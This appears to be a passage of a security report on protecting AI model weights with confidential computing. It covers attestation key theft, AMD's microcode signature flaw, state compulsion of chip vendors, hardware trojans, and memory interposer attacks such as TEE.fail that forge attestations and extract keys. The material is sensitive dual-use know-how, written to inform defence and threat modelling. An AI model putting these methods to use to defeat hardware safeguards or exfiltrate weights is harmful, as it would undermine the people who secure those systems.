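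Manufacturers usually respond to a stolen key by revoking it, which means publishing a notice that nobody should trust the key so that verifiers reject it. This limits how long a thief can use the key, provided that someone notices the theft and verifiers act promptly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes a 2022 case in which vulnerable platforms still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. Revoking one chip's key disrupts little, but revoking a root key would disable attestation for every customer who depends on it, so a vendor may hesitate to revoke one.

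### A signature flaw that made the key unnecessary

AMD's processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed. In September 2024, Google's security team reported to AMD that it had found a way around this check without stealing AMD's key. The flaw became public in February 2025 as CVE-2024-56161.

A company that signs a large file signs only the file's hash. This is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash, because the signature would be valid for both. AMD had used a function that becomes unsafe once an outsider knows a certain value inside it, and Google's researchers later reported that AMD had taken this value from a published example in a US government standard. The researchers could therefore write their own microcode and give it a hash that AMD's processors would accept. Their harmless demonstration made the processor's random number generator return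 4 every time.

Google warned that malicious microcode could compromise workloads running under AMD's SEV-SNP. The flaw that made this possible affected several generations of AMD's server processors. The attack requires administrator control of the host, from outside the protected virtual machine, but no special equipment or physical access. Getting that control would be a serious obstacle for most attackers, but confidential computing is meant to protect against someone who already has it.

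AMD issued a fix, and customers can use the version numbers in an attestation report to refuse machines that lack it, as ANSSI recommends. The episode supports the vendors in one respect, because outside researchers found the flaw, told AMD and waited for the repair. A state that found it first would have kept it secret. Until the fix, every customer was trusting a signature undermined by a flaw that AMD had shipped for years.

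An attacker can also extract a key from the silicon, usually through a physical attack, or exploit flaws that make the hardware issue false reports, as the Fabricked attack does on AMD processors.

### What governments can order a company to do

No government is publicly known to have compelled Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or any other TEE maker to sign false attestations, sign altered firmware or surrender attestation keys. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because several of the relevant laws forbid recipients from disclosing orders. Concern about compulsion is based on what the laws permit and on what governments have asked of other technology companies.

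The nearest precedent for ordering a vendor to sign altered firmware is the FBI's dispute with Apple. In February 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version of its operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It refused, and the government dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone. A magistrate in New York had ruled for Apple in a separate case, and the courts never settled whether the Act allows such an order.

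A chip maker could face a technically similar demand, since its processors also run only firmware it has signed. Signing takes seconds, and although writing convincing altered firmware takes longer, weeks of work by ten people would be a tiny effort for a state-level operation.

Courts have also ordered a company to surrender a key. In 2013 the FBI wanted information about one customer of Lavabit, an encrypted email service, and obtained an order for the private keys that protected the connections of all of its more than 400,000 customers. The owner handed the keys over after a court held him in contempt, then closed the company. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Lavabit had not raised its objections in time. An order for a vendor's certificate-signing key would likewise reach far beyond its target.

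Intelligence law is more relevant to secret operations than criminal law is. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct "electronic communication service providers" to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* claims that a 2024 amendment, RISAA, explicitly brought hardware manufacturers under this law, and that secret orders could therefore compel Intel and AMD to cooperate.

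That goes further than the wording of the amendment, which added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications and does not name chip makers. A company that sells a processor and then has no contact with it does not obviously fit that description. A chip maker that also runs an attestation service or delivers firmware updates might fit better, though model weights are not obviously communications. The government's interpretation may be secret, so outsiders can't rule out the broader reading. Techzine also reports that the amendment's two-year term ran out in April 2026 and that Congress extended it by 45 days while it debated reforms.

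A 2018 Australian law explicitly lets agencies demand technical help from companies that make components for communications equipment used in Australia, but it forbids demands that would introduce a systemic weakness into a product.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to issue technical capability notices, which oblige telecommunications operators to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. A notice can require an operator to remove encryption it applied itself, and can be given to companies abroad. The recipient may not reveal the notice without permission. The definition of an operator is broad and can include cloud services, so a notice could plausibly cover a provider's key release service. It is again doubtful whether the definition covers a company that only sells chips.

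The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice, demanding access to users' encrypted cloud backups worldwide. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of weakening it, and challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, according to the *Financial Times*, the British government had issued a new notice limited to British users' data. The public learned of this through leaks, a visible change to a consumer product and a dispute between allied governments. A chip maker that signed one piece of firmware for one target would leave fewer traces.

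China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader on paper. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep it secret, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. The Chinese government denies that it requires companies to install backdoors, and lawyers disagree about how far the general duty extends. But a company or employee in China is unlikely to be able to fight an order in open court, as Apple did. Since 2021, separate rules have also required suppliers of network products in China to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days, so the state can learn of some flaws before customers have a fix.

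A state that owns the vendor does not need legal orders. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. They had it sell machines whose encryption they could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Journalists in the United States, Germany and Switzerland documented the operation in 2020. Covert ownership of a public company the size of NVIDIA is hardly conceivable, but a state might buy a smaller firm that verifies attestations, stores keys or supplies firmware.

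### Public logs as a defence against secret orders

If a chip maker had to publish a record of every firmware version it signed, and verifiers rejected any version missing from the record, the maker could not quietly sign a special version for one target. For verifiers to accept the altered firmware, the maker would have to publish it, and researchers could then examine it.

Apple already does something similar for the servers that run its AI features. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple enters every production build in a public log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose attested measurements match an entry. Apple has also released tools that let outsiders test the software.

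A log of firmware versions makes compelled signing harder to hide, but it depends on the chip truthfully reporting which firmware it is running, and altered firmware might control the part that writes the report. A log also doesn't protect against a stolen attestation key, because the thief can sign a report that names a version in the log. Without a log, a lab can get some of the benefit by installing firmware itself and checking that its copy is identical to what other customers received. The vendor would then have to send the altered version to everyone to reach one lab.

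### Which state can order which vendor

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the United States is the state best placed to compel them, and such orders mainly endanger labs in other countries. A French or Chinese lab that relies on these companies' attestation has to assume that American law will restrain the US government or that the companies would resist. An American lab has less to fear from such orders, since its own government could approach it directly.

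For an American lab worried about China, legal compulsion of the chip maker is a much weaker threat, because Beijing can't order Intel's headquarters to sign anything. It could pressure employees who are in China or have family there, though this is hard to distinguish from recruiting insiders. Those employees may have no access to the signing keys if the company keeps the keys in the United States and requires several people to approve their use. They might still provide source code, design documents or news of unfixed flaws, which would help with other kinds of attack.

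The government of the country where the machine is located can compel the data centre's owner, the local engineers and any local company that runs the attestation or key release service. The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, points out that an operator has physical access and extensive ways to manipulate hardware and software. The host government can take control of these without the chip maker's help. For a lab that sends weights abroad, the sensible response is to keep the key release service in its own country and assume that the remote site's staff will do what their government tells them.

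Another proposal is to require attestations from two vendors, such as Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both. In the usual design, corrupting either one is enough, because both devices handle the weights in plaintext. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could buy a genuine NVIDIA GPU, obtain a genuine report from it, forge the CPU's report, and read the weights once they are decrypted on the CPU side. With a stolen NVIDIA key, the attacker could have a genuine protected virtual machine send the weights to a fake GPU.

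A second vendor helps only if it vouches for the same machine, for instance through a separate security chip that the lab installed. Even then, the US government could give orders to both vendors if they are American. A joint order would be unlikely if the vendors were in rival countries, but a lab may not find a pair that it trusts and that can run its model.

### The dispute over European sovereignty

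European governments have debated the same problem as "digital sovereignty", meaning the ability to use technology without depending on foreign powers. *Trust is good confidential computing is better*, from the German internet industry association eco, presents confidential computing as a way for public authorities to process highly sensitive data and links it to Europe's wish for sovereignty. If a German agency can rent an American cloud whose operator can't read its data, the operator's nationality matters less.

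In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, Sardar (2026) argues that confidential computing breaks European sovereignty because users have to trust chip makers outside Europe. He thinks American users have a problem too, because an attacker could relay their connections to a machine anywhere in the world. The first argument concerns who could betray the user and is hard to dispute, but the second depends on a protocol that engineers may be able to improve.

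Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) considers sovereignty to include more than secrecy. In an interview for SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), its vice president, Thomas Caspers, says that it also matters whether supply chains are secure and whether services would keep working if conditions suddenly changed, not only where data is stored. Confidential computing does not ensure continuity, since a foreign supplier can still stop delivering chips or updates. The BSI told the German parliament in a statement that Europe depends on suppliers outside the EU for almost all strategically important IT components, including processors. SC Media lists the agency among those who question how effective confidential computing is for true sovereignty.

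In April 2026 the BSI published criteria for cloud autonomy, known as C3A, which cover six areas, including legal jurisdiction and the supply chain. The BSI describes them as guidance that is not binding in itself, according to arc42's *C3A*, and customers choose the criteria that suit their risks. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objects that the criteria don't protect against American laws and reinforce dependence on the largest technology companies. The objection may still be right even though CISPE's members compete with those companies and would gain from stricter rules.

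France's SecNumCloud certification has nearly 1,200 requirements and is designed to shield cloud operators from foreign legal orders, but it doesn't certify the processor. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has acknowledged that every cloud service depends on components whose design and updates Europe doesn't fully control.

Techzine presents two experts who disagree about how much this matters. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture, worries about the management processors inside Intel and AMD chips, which run beneath the operating system. Because Intel's version can share the host's network address, a firewall can't easily separate its traffic from the host's, and he expects nation states would find a way to use it. Aurélien Francillon, a French researcher who has built firmware backdoors, replies that a backdoor is little use if an attacker must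 first get past the operator's isolated networks and monitoring.

Their argument is about servers in general and doesn't show that Intel's management processor can read memory inside a TEE. The risk is more direct with AMD, whose security processor manages the memory encryption keys for protected virtual machines, so altered firmware there could undermine the protection. Francillon's castle is easier to build for a lab's own isolated site than for a public cloud that must accept traffic from millions of users.

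European chips would remove the dependence on American vendors, but Francillon expects the open RISC-V processor design to take decades to become competitive in data centres. Until then, a European lab that fears an American order to its vendor can hold its own keys, compare firmware with other customers' copies before installing it, and keep the machines off outside networks so that a vendor acting under orders cannot easily get in or extract the weights.

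## Implants added before the hardware arrives

A chip maker that guards its keys and resists secret orders still has to pass its designs and products to other companies. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and firms such as Foxconn and Quanta build them into servers, which then travel to data centres around the world. At many points on this route, an attacker could add an implant (a malicious change to the hardware or firmware). The lab would then receive a compromised machine and check it mainly through an attestation that the machine itself produces.

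### What attestation can reveal

The hashes in an attestation come from a chain. A protected chip starts by running code stored permanently inside it, which hashes the next piece of firmware before starting it, and that firmware does the same for the piece after it. But nothing runs before the first code, so the chip has no independent way to check that code. A hash of software also gives no information about the circuits that run it.

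If an attacker alters firmware that starts after the root of trust, the firmware's hash changes, and a verifier that expects the approved value rejects the machine. If the attacker alters the root of trust instead, the altered root can record the approved hash while the chip runs something else. The attacker could also alter the circuits beneath the software, such as those that keep one program out of another's memory. Every hash would then be correct, because the software is the approved version, but the isolation would no longer work.

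Attestation therefore covers only what the root of trust measures, and only if it measures correctly. A cloud provider that buys its chips from Intel and NVIDIA can't see inside them either, so it will find it hard to give the guarantee that Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect from the service provider.

### From design to delivery

In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) divide a chip's life into eight stages. They conclude that an attacker can insert a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit inside the chip, at only three: design, the integration of components from different designers, and manufacturing.

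The researchers consider designers the most dangerous of the three parties. On their scale of relative severity, a conspiracy of all three scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer it scores 6. A designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testing is very unlikely to activate, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout. The scores are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

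After manufacturing, an attacker can still alter what surrounds the chip or the firmware it runs.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Who has access | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Any circuit, including the root of trust | The chip maker's engineers; suppliers of ready-made circuit designs or design software | No |
| Fabrication | Individual transistors or small groups of them | Foundry staff; anyone who can change the design files on the way | No |
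| Packaging and testing | Components inside the package; test results | Staff of packaging and testing companies | Probably not |
| Loading of keys | Nothing in the chip, but an attacker could copy its keys | Staff who run the loading equipment | No |
| Board assembly | Extra chips or changed wiring on the circuit board | Assemblers and their subcontractors | Usually not, though encryption limits what an extra chip can read |
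| Loading of firmware | Firmware of the CPU, the GPU or the board | Server makers and firmware suppliers | Yes, for firmware that the root of trust measures |
| Shipping | Boards, firmware or whole chips | Carriers, customs officers, intelligence services | Only for changes to measured firmware |

An attacker may need only modest access at a foundry. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single employee with access to the design files and no accomplices could swap a few cells for others, and normal production would then build the altered chip.

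A modern AI accelerator has its memory chips beside the processor in the same package, and the weights may be unencrypted there. A component inserted between the two during packaging could in principle read the weights. No such device is publicly known, and it would be hard to build one that kept up with the memory's speed.

Confidential computing gives more protection against implants on the circuit board. A chip hidden on an ordinary server's board might read the weights as they pass. In a confidential system, the weights cross the board encrypted, so the same chip would capture mostly ciphertext unless it could exploit a weakness in the encryption.

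The board also carries a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Confidential computing treats it as part of the untrusted host, so the TEE's attestation doesn't have to cover its firmware. In 2025 the security company Binarly reported flaws that let attackers get malicious firmware past the signature check on some of Supermicro's controllers. An implant in the controller could give an attacker lasting control of the host, which attacks such as the one that used AMD's microcode flaw start from.

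### What states are known to have done

The best-documented implants were installed during shipping. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 newsletter from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, describing how NSA staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to foreign targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged it and sent it on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. In one case, an implant connected to the NSA after several months, and the agency then used it to explore the target's network.

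A catalogue of NSA tools, published by *Der Spiegel* in December 2013, lists an implant for Dell servers. To install it, staff removed the motherboard and attached a device to the processor's debugging connection. This is close to the kind of "gross" change that the Confidential Computing Consortium expects confidential computing to cover.

These documents are strong evidence that a state can gain access to hardware in transit and has done so routinely, but weaker evidence about confidential computing, because this equipment predates it and had no comparable attestation to defeat.

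A state can also control the manufacturing. In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies, and its prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had run the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious. A pager is far simpler than an AI server, but the operation shows that a state will spend years setting up a false supplier, and that a target who expects tampering can still miss it.

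### Trojans that researchers have designed and built

No government is known to have put a malicious circuit inside a commercial processor. The evidence that it is possible comes from laboratories.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) proposed a trojan that adds no wires or transistors. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 without changing its visible layout. The researchers applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, but did not manufacture the altered chip.

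The altered generator still produces 128-bit numbers, but the attacker can choose how many of those bits are unpredictable. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* quotes the researchers as saying that the output passes both the chip's built-in self-test and NIST's tests for randomness. In a conference talk, Becker (2013) showed that the self-test can miss the alteration because it reduces 512 bits of output to a short checksum, and an attacker can look for changes that leave the checksum the same. The output also passed NIST's tests with only 32 unpredictable bits.

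A trojan like this would be well suited to stealing weights. If the private key that the TEE generates for key release depended on only 32 unpredictable bits, it would have about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who recorded the exchange and tested a million guesses per second would try them all in 72 minutes. The attestation would be genuine and the inference code unaltered. Real systems may combine several random numbers to make a key. An attacker might then have to leave fewer unpredictable bits in each, which randomness tests might detect.

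In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) went further by having a working chip made. Their trojan contains a capacitor, which stores electrical charge, connected to a wire that rarely changes value in normal use. Each change adds a little charge, which then leaks away. But if a program repeatedly changes the wire's value fast enough, the capacitor fills and the trojan flips the bit that records whether a program has full privileges. This gives an ordinary program complete control of the processor.

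The team built the trojan into an open-source processor with 65-nanometre transistors. It occupied less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area, and its power use was far smaller than the processor's normal power fluctuations. It worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered it. The trojan can be built with as few as one cell, compared with 91 for a purely digital version.

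Yang and colleagues expect a similar trojan to be easier to hide in an Intel or AMD processor, which has many more suitable wires, but harder to trigger reliably because of duplicated circuits. The attacker also has to run the trigger program on the altered chip. A hostile cloud operator could do this easily, but it would be much harder at a lab's own site, where the machines that hold the weights run only approved code.

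### The disputed report about Supermicro

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. It said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 mostly unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

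Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021. Thousands of Supermicro's customers had reason to look for the altered boards, but nobody has publicly produced one, so the report can't serve as evidence that the attack happened. The technique is plausible, however. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a chip costing about $2 onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to gain administrator access.

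No implant in an AI accelerator has been publicly confirmed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, but the regulator published no evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. The following month Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, sometimes inside the servers, to catch smuggling to China. If the report is right, a government has already opened AI servers in transit and added hardware, though only for tracking.

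The absence of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance because people rarely look inside these chips. The necessary inspection is slow and destroys the chip.

### Looking for trojans with a microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in 2023, reports the most informative test so far. The researchers had four real chips, with transistors of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the design files for each. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one team made ten small changes to each chip's design files. A second team, which did not know what the changes were or where to find them, ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the files.

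The second team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres and missed three at 28. In all three, the first team had replaced one working cell with another. Cells added where the design had only filler were easier to spot, and the second team found them all. The software also raised about 500 false alarms, most of them on the 28-nanometre chip.

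Sharper images of the same kind would not fully solve this problem, because some cells that do different things look almost the same. Dorschel and colleagues found this when they reanalysed the images, averaging many pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise and then comparing the types. All four sets contained such pairs, usually because one cell produces the opposite output of the other. The 28-nanometre set had five pairs that their method could not tell apart at all, while each of the others had one or none.

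They then designed a trojan that uses such pairs. Replacing two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made a small processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture it, and this simple version would soon be noticed in use because forbidden operations would succeed. A stealthier version would need a trigger and more replaced cells.

Their improved method found all 40 of the original changes. When they redesigned the 28-nanometre chip without the five confusable pairs, its area, speed and power use each changed by less than 0.05 percent. A chip maker could take this precaution, but a lab that buys finished chips can't.

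AI accelerators use much smaller transistors than any of these chips do. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to distinguish as transistors shrink further, though they had only one set at 28 nanometres and none below it.

Chip size is another obstacle. Photographing less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. NVIDIA's H100 GPU measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same pace would need about three and a half years. Using faster microscopes, running several in parallel or photographing only the root of trust could shorten this, but each chip would still be a research project. X-ray methods might eventually image a chip without destroying it, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) quotes an assessment that they are still at an early stage.

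### One altered machine among 10,000

Because inspection destroys chips, a lab can inspect only a sample and has to infer the condition of the rest. If an attacker has altered one machine in a delivery of 10,000 and the lab inspects 100 at random, the chance that the sample includes the altered machine is 1 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the lab would have to inspect 9,500 machines. Both figures hold only if the inspectors would recognise the implant when they saw it.

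Sampling works much better against widespread tampering. The same inspection has an almost 10 percent chance of including at least one altered machine if there are ten, and about a 64 percent chance if there are 100.

How many machines an implant affects depends on when the attacker adds it. Foundries print every chip of a given design from the same masks, so a trojan in the masks appears in all of them, and a sufficiently good inspection of any one chip could expose it. An attacker who intercepts a shipment can alter a single server, but usually by changing boards and firmware, which a lab can examine without destroying anything. The worst case for the lab is an attacker who has a few chips specially made and swaps them in during delivery. This requires a separate set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced chip, but a state-level attacker could afford it.

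The lab can reduce the risk by choosing at random, after delivery, which machines will hold its most valuable model. If it needs only 200 of the 10,000, a single altered machine has a 2 percent chance of being chosen. Buying through intermediaries also makes it harder to target a particular customer. After the NSA disclosures, Cisco said it would ship equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses for this reason.

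### What the proposed defences would achieve

Thiergart and colleagues list many supply-chain controls in their draft SL5 standard. A lab would keep an inventory of its suppliers ranked by how critical they are. It would assess those suppliers continuously and require them to impose the same security terms on their subcontractors. It would buy from approved manufacturers and screen outside developers who work on critical parts. It would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. For some components, a lab with government help might use the US Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits chip plants for defence work.

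The draft also asks labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would catch a faulty or crudely altered chip. A weakened random number generator or a trojan that waits for a rare trigger would pass all three. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". They want chip makers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design and manufacturing, which a lab can request but not easily verify.

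Better records would help detect swapped parts. At an April 2025 workshop attended by AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and others, industry participants named tracing chips through the supply chain as their top goal for both the following year and 2028 to 2029, according to NIST (2026). Tracing could expose a chip that went missing for a week or arrived with the wrong identity, but not a change made by a company that was supposed to have the chip at the time.

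Another proposal is to make the root of trust open to inspection. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped to start, publishes a complete design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have backed, is an open root-of-trust design that companies can build into their own processors. Outsiders can study the circuits and the first code they run, so a malicious designer, the party that Rekhi and colleagues consider most dangerous, would find it harder to hide something there.

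But a published design doesn't prove that the foundry followed it. OpenTitan's main processor is Ibex, the same open design in which Dorschel and colleagues placed their trojan. To compare a finished chip with its design, inspectors also need the detailed layout, which foundries usually treat as confidential. Yang and colleagues note that a public specification also helps an attacker at the foundry work out which circuits to alter. Openness still seems worthwhile, since a state-level attacker could probably obtain a secret design anyway.

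Supplier diversity helps only in some arrangements. The SL5 draft requires data travelling between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers in sequence, so an implant in one device leaves the other's encryption intact. Buying half the servers from one company and half from another increases the risk if every server receives the weights, because the attacker can choose whichever supplier is easier to penetrate. Yang and colleagues discuss splitting the manufacture of a single chip, with an untrusted foundry making most of it and a trusted one then adding some of the wiring, so that the untrusted foundry can't easily tell what each circuit does.

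The strongest counterargument is probably that an implant must also get the weights out. The NSA's implants contacted the agency over the target's own network. A machine on an isolated site has no outside connection, and if the site also limits outgoing data, an implant could read a terabyte of weights but have no way to send them out.

This reply is weaker if the attacker only needs the key. An altered chip could hide the 32-byte key in the random-looking values that encrypted messages and attestation reports normally contain. A chip with a weakened random number generator wouldn't have to send anything, because the attacker could work out the key from a recording of the key exchange. In either case, the attacker would still need the encrypted weights. A lab can keep the weights and the key exchange out of reach inside its own building, but a government that controls a rented site abroad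 may already have copies, because the encrypted file and the key-exchange messages both pass through the host.

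## Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Someone who opens a server's case after delivery may be able to steal secrets from it even if it arrived without an implant. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to memory, so a person with a probe should capture only ciphertext. Between December 2024 and October 2025, university researchers published four attacks that recovered secrets anyway, using equipment that cost between about $10 and $1,000. Three of them use an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. All four exploit choices Intel and AMD made so that encryption could cover a whole server's memory.

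### Why server memory encryption leaks

Server memory sits on removable modules, and data travels between them and the processor over wires that anyone who opens the case can reach. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence against physical attacks, explains that current TEEs use deterministic encryption, whose output depends only on the secret key, the data and the physical address. If a program stores the same data at the same address twice, the memory receives the same ciphertext twice.

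The table shows five writes to memory, with invented values and shortened ciphertexts. The last column uses an encryption method that mixes in a version number, which increases each time the program writes to that address.

| Write | Address | Value stored | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a version number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7 | A4F1 | 5B20 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 0D92 | E17C |
| 3 | A | 7 | A4F1 | 83D6 |
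| 4 | B | 7 | C638 | 2F09 |
| 5 | A | 7 | A4F1 | 91AB |

Someone who records the deterministic ciphertexts can see that writes 1, 3 and 5 put the same value at address A, even though they can't decrypt it. If they know from the program's published code that it always starts by storing a 7 there, they know all three values are 7. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary for that address. They need a separate dictionary for address B, where 7 encrypts to a different ciphertext. Version numbers make a dictionary useless because the ciphertexts no longer repeat.

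Memory needs integrity and freshness as well as secrecy. Integrity means that the processor detects changes to the stored data, and freshness means that it detects old, previously valid data that someone has put back. After write 2, an attacker could restore the ciphertext A4F1, and a processor without a freshness check would read a 7 again. That could be serious if the value recorded whether a user had permission to do something.

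Intel's original SGX, built for desktop and laptop processors, provided all of these protections. It stored the version numbers in memory, where an attacker could also have put back old ones, so it protected them with a tree of checks whose root never left the processor. However, each access to protected memory could require several more to check the tree.

This adds a lot of overhead on a large machine. In the SGX-like scheme that *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes, every 64-byte block of data has a 64-bit version number, which adds an eighth to the memory required. In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) estimate that more compact counters would take up over 8 GB on a server with 512 GB of memory. In their simulations, the tree alone slowed ordinary benchmark programs by 17 percent on the original SGX, which protected at most 256 MB, and by 34 percent on a research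 design that covered 512 GB. These figures probably overstate the overhead for serving an AI model, since most of that work happens in the GPU's own memory.

Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Its engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) describe the consequences in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, first published in 2021. The server version provides neither integrity nor freshness against hardware attacks. It protects secrecy only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. It therefore doesn't protect secrecy against an interposer that monitors the wires continuously.

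Researchers have proposed ways to restore the protection against replayed data that Intel removed, with less loss of speed. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports a 10 percent slowdown compared with today's encryption. But this is an academic design, and a server owner can't add it to a processor that is already installed.

### Four attacks for about $1,000 or less

A memory module contains a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor at startup. BadRAM, the earliest of the four attacks, makes that chip report a false size, according to SecurityWeek. Two addresses then lead to the same physical location, and an attacker can use one to access data that the processor protects under the other. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) put the total cost at about $10 and say the attacker needs access to the memory module only once. They used the attack to break the attestation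 of AMD's SEV-SNP.

AMD responded by adding a startup check for memory addresses that share a location. Intel already had one, because Johnson and colleagues had recognised that the server version of SGX needed it. Johnson and colleagues also wrote that no hardware they could add would detect such overlaps within protected memory while the machine was running.

Battering RAM exploits that gap. Researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham published the attack in September 2025. Its interposer behaves normally during the startup check and creates the overlapping addresses afterwards. According to KU Leuven, the device costs less than €50 and works on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel acknowledges that the attack lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will and puts secrets, including attestation keys, at risk.

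WireTap, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the encrypted traffic. Its interposer copies the traffic to a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, and the attacker builds a dictionary like the one in the toy example. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000, with WireTap's at the upper end. Both interposers work on DDR4, an older type of memory, so these attacks did not show whether newer servers were vulnerable.

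The WireTap team ended that hope in October 2025 with TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, say they built the interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had shown in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone watching the wires could follow which addresses a protected program used, but Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for the equipment for that kind of attack.

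TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system kernel, the core program that manages the machine. The cheap interposer can monitor only one of roughly 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel and to control when the protected program ran. This requirement would stop a visitor who had only a few minutes alone with the server and no administrator access, but not a dishonest operator, who already controls the kernel.

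The researchers mainly targeted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. A small Intel program signs with this key inside a TEE. For each signature, the program looks up a series of entries in a short table, and a few bits of a secret number determine each lookup. Deterministic encryption let the researchers match the entries the program read to the entries in the table. If each lookup used four bits, 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number. Observing one signing operation gave them enough information to work out the key.

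The processor was fully up to date, and Intel's attestation system rated it up to date, so customers who follow the usual advice to reject outdated machines would have accepted it. With the key, the researchers could sign any attestation report they liked.

They then got around NVIDIA's protection for GPUs without breaking the GPU or stealing its key. They took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside the forged report for the CPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

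The researchers also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the ciphertext is still visible on the wires. They also took a private key directly from the protected program of a blockchain network called Secret, without needing Intel's attestation key. A TEE that receives the key to a model's weights decrypts it with its own private key. That private key might be vulnerable in the same way, so better protection of the chip's attestation key would not be enough.

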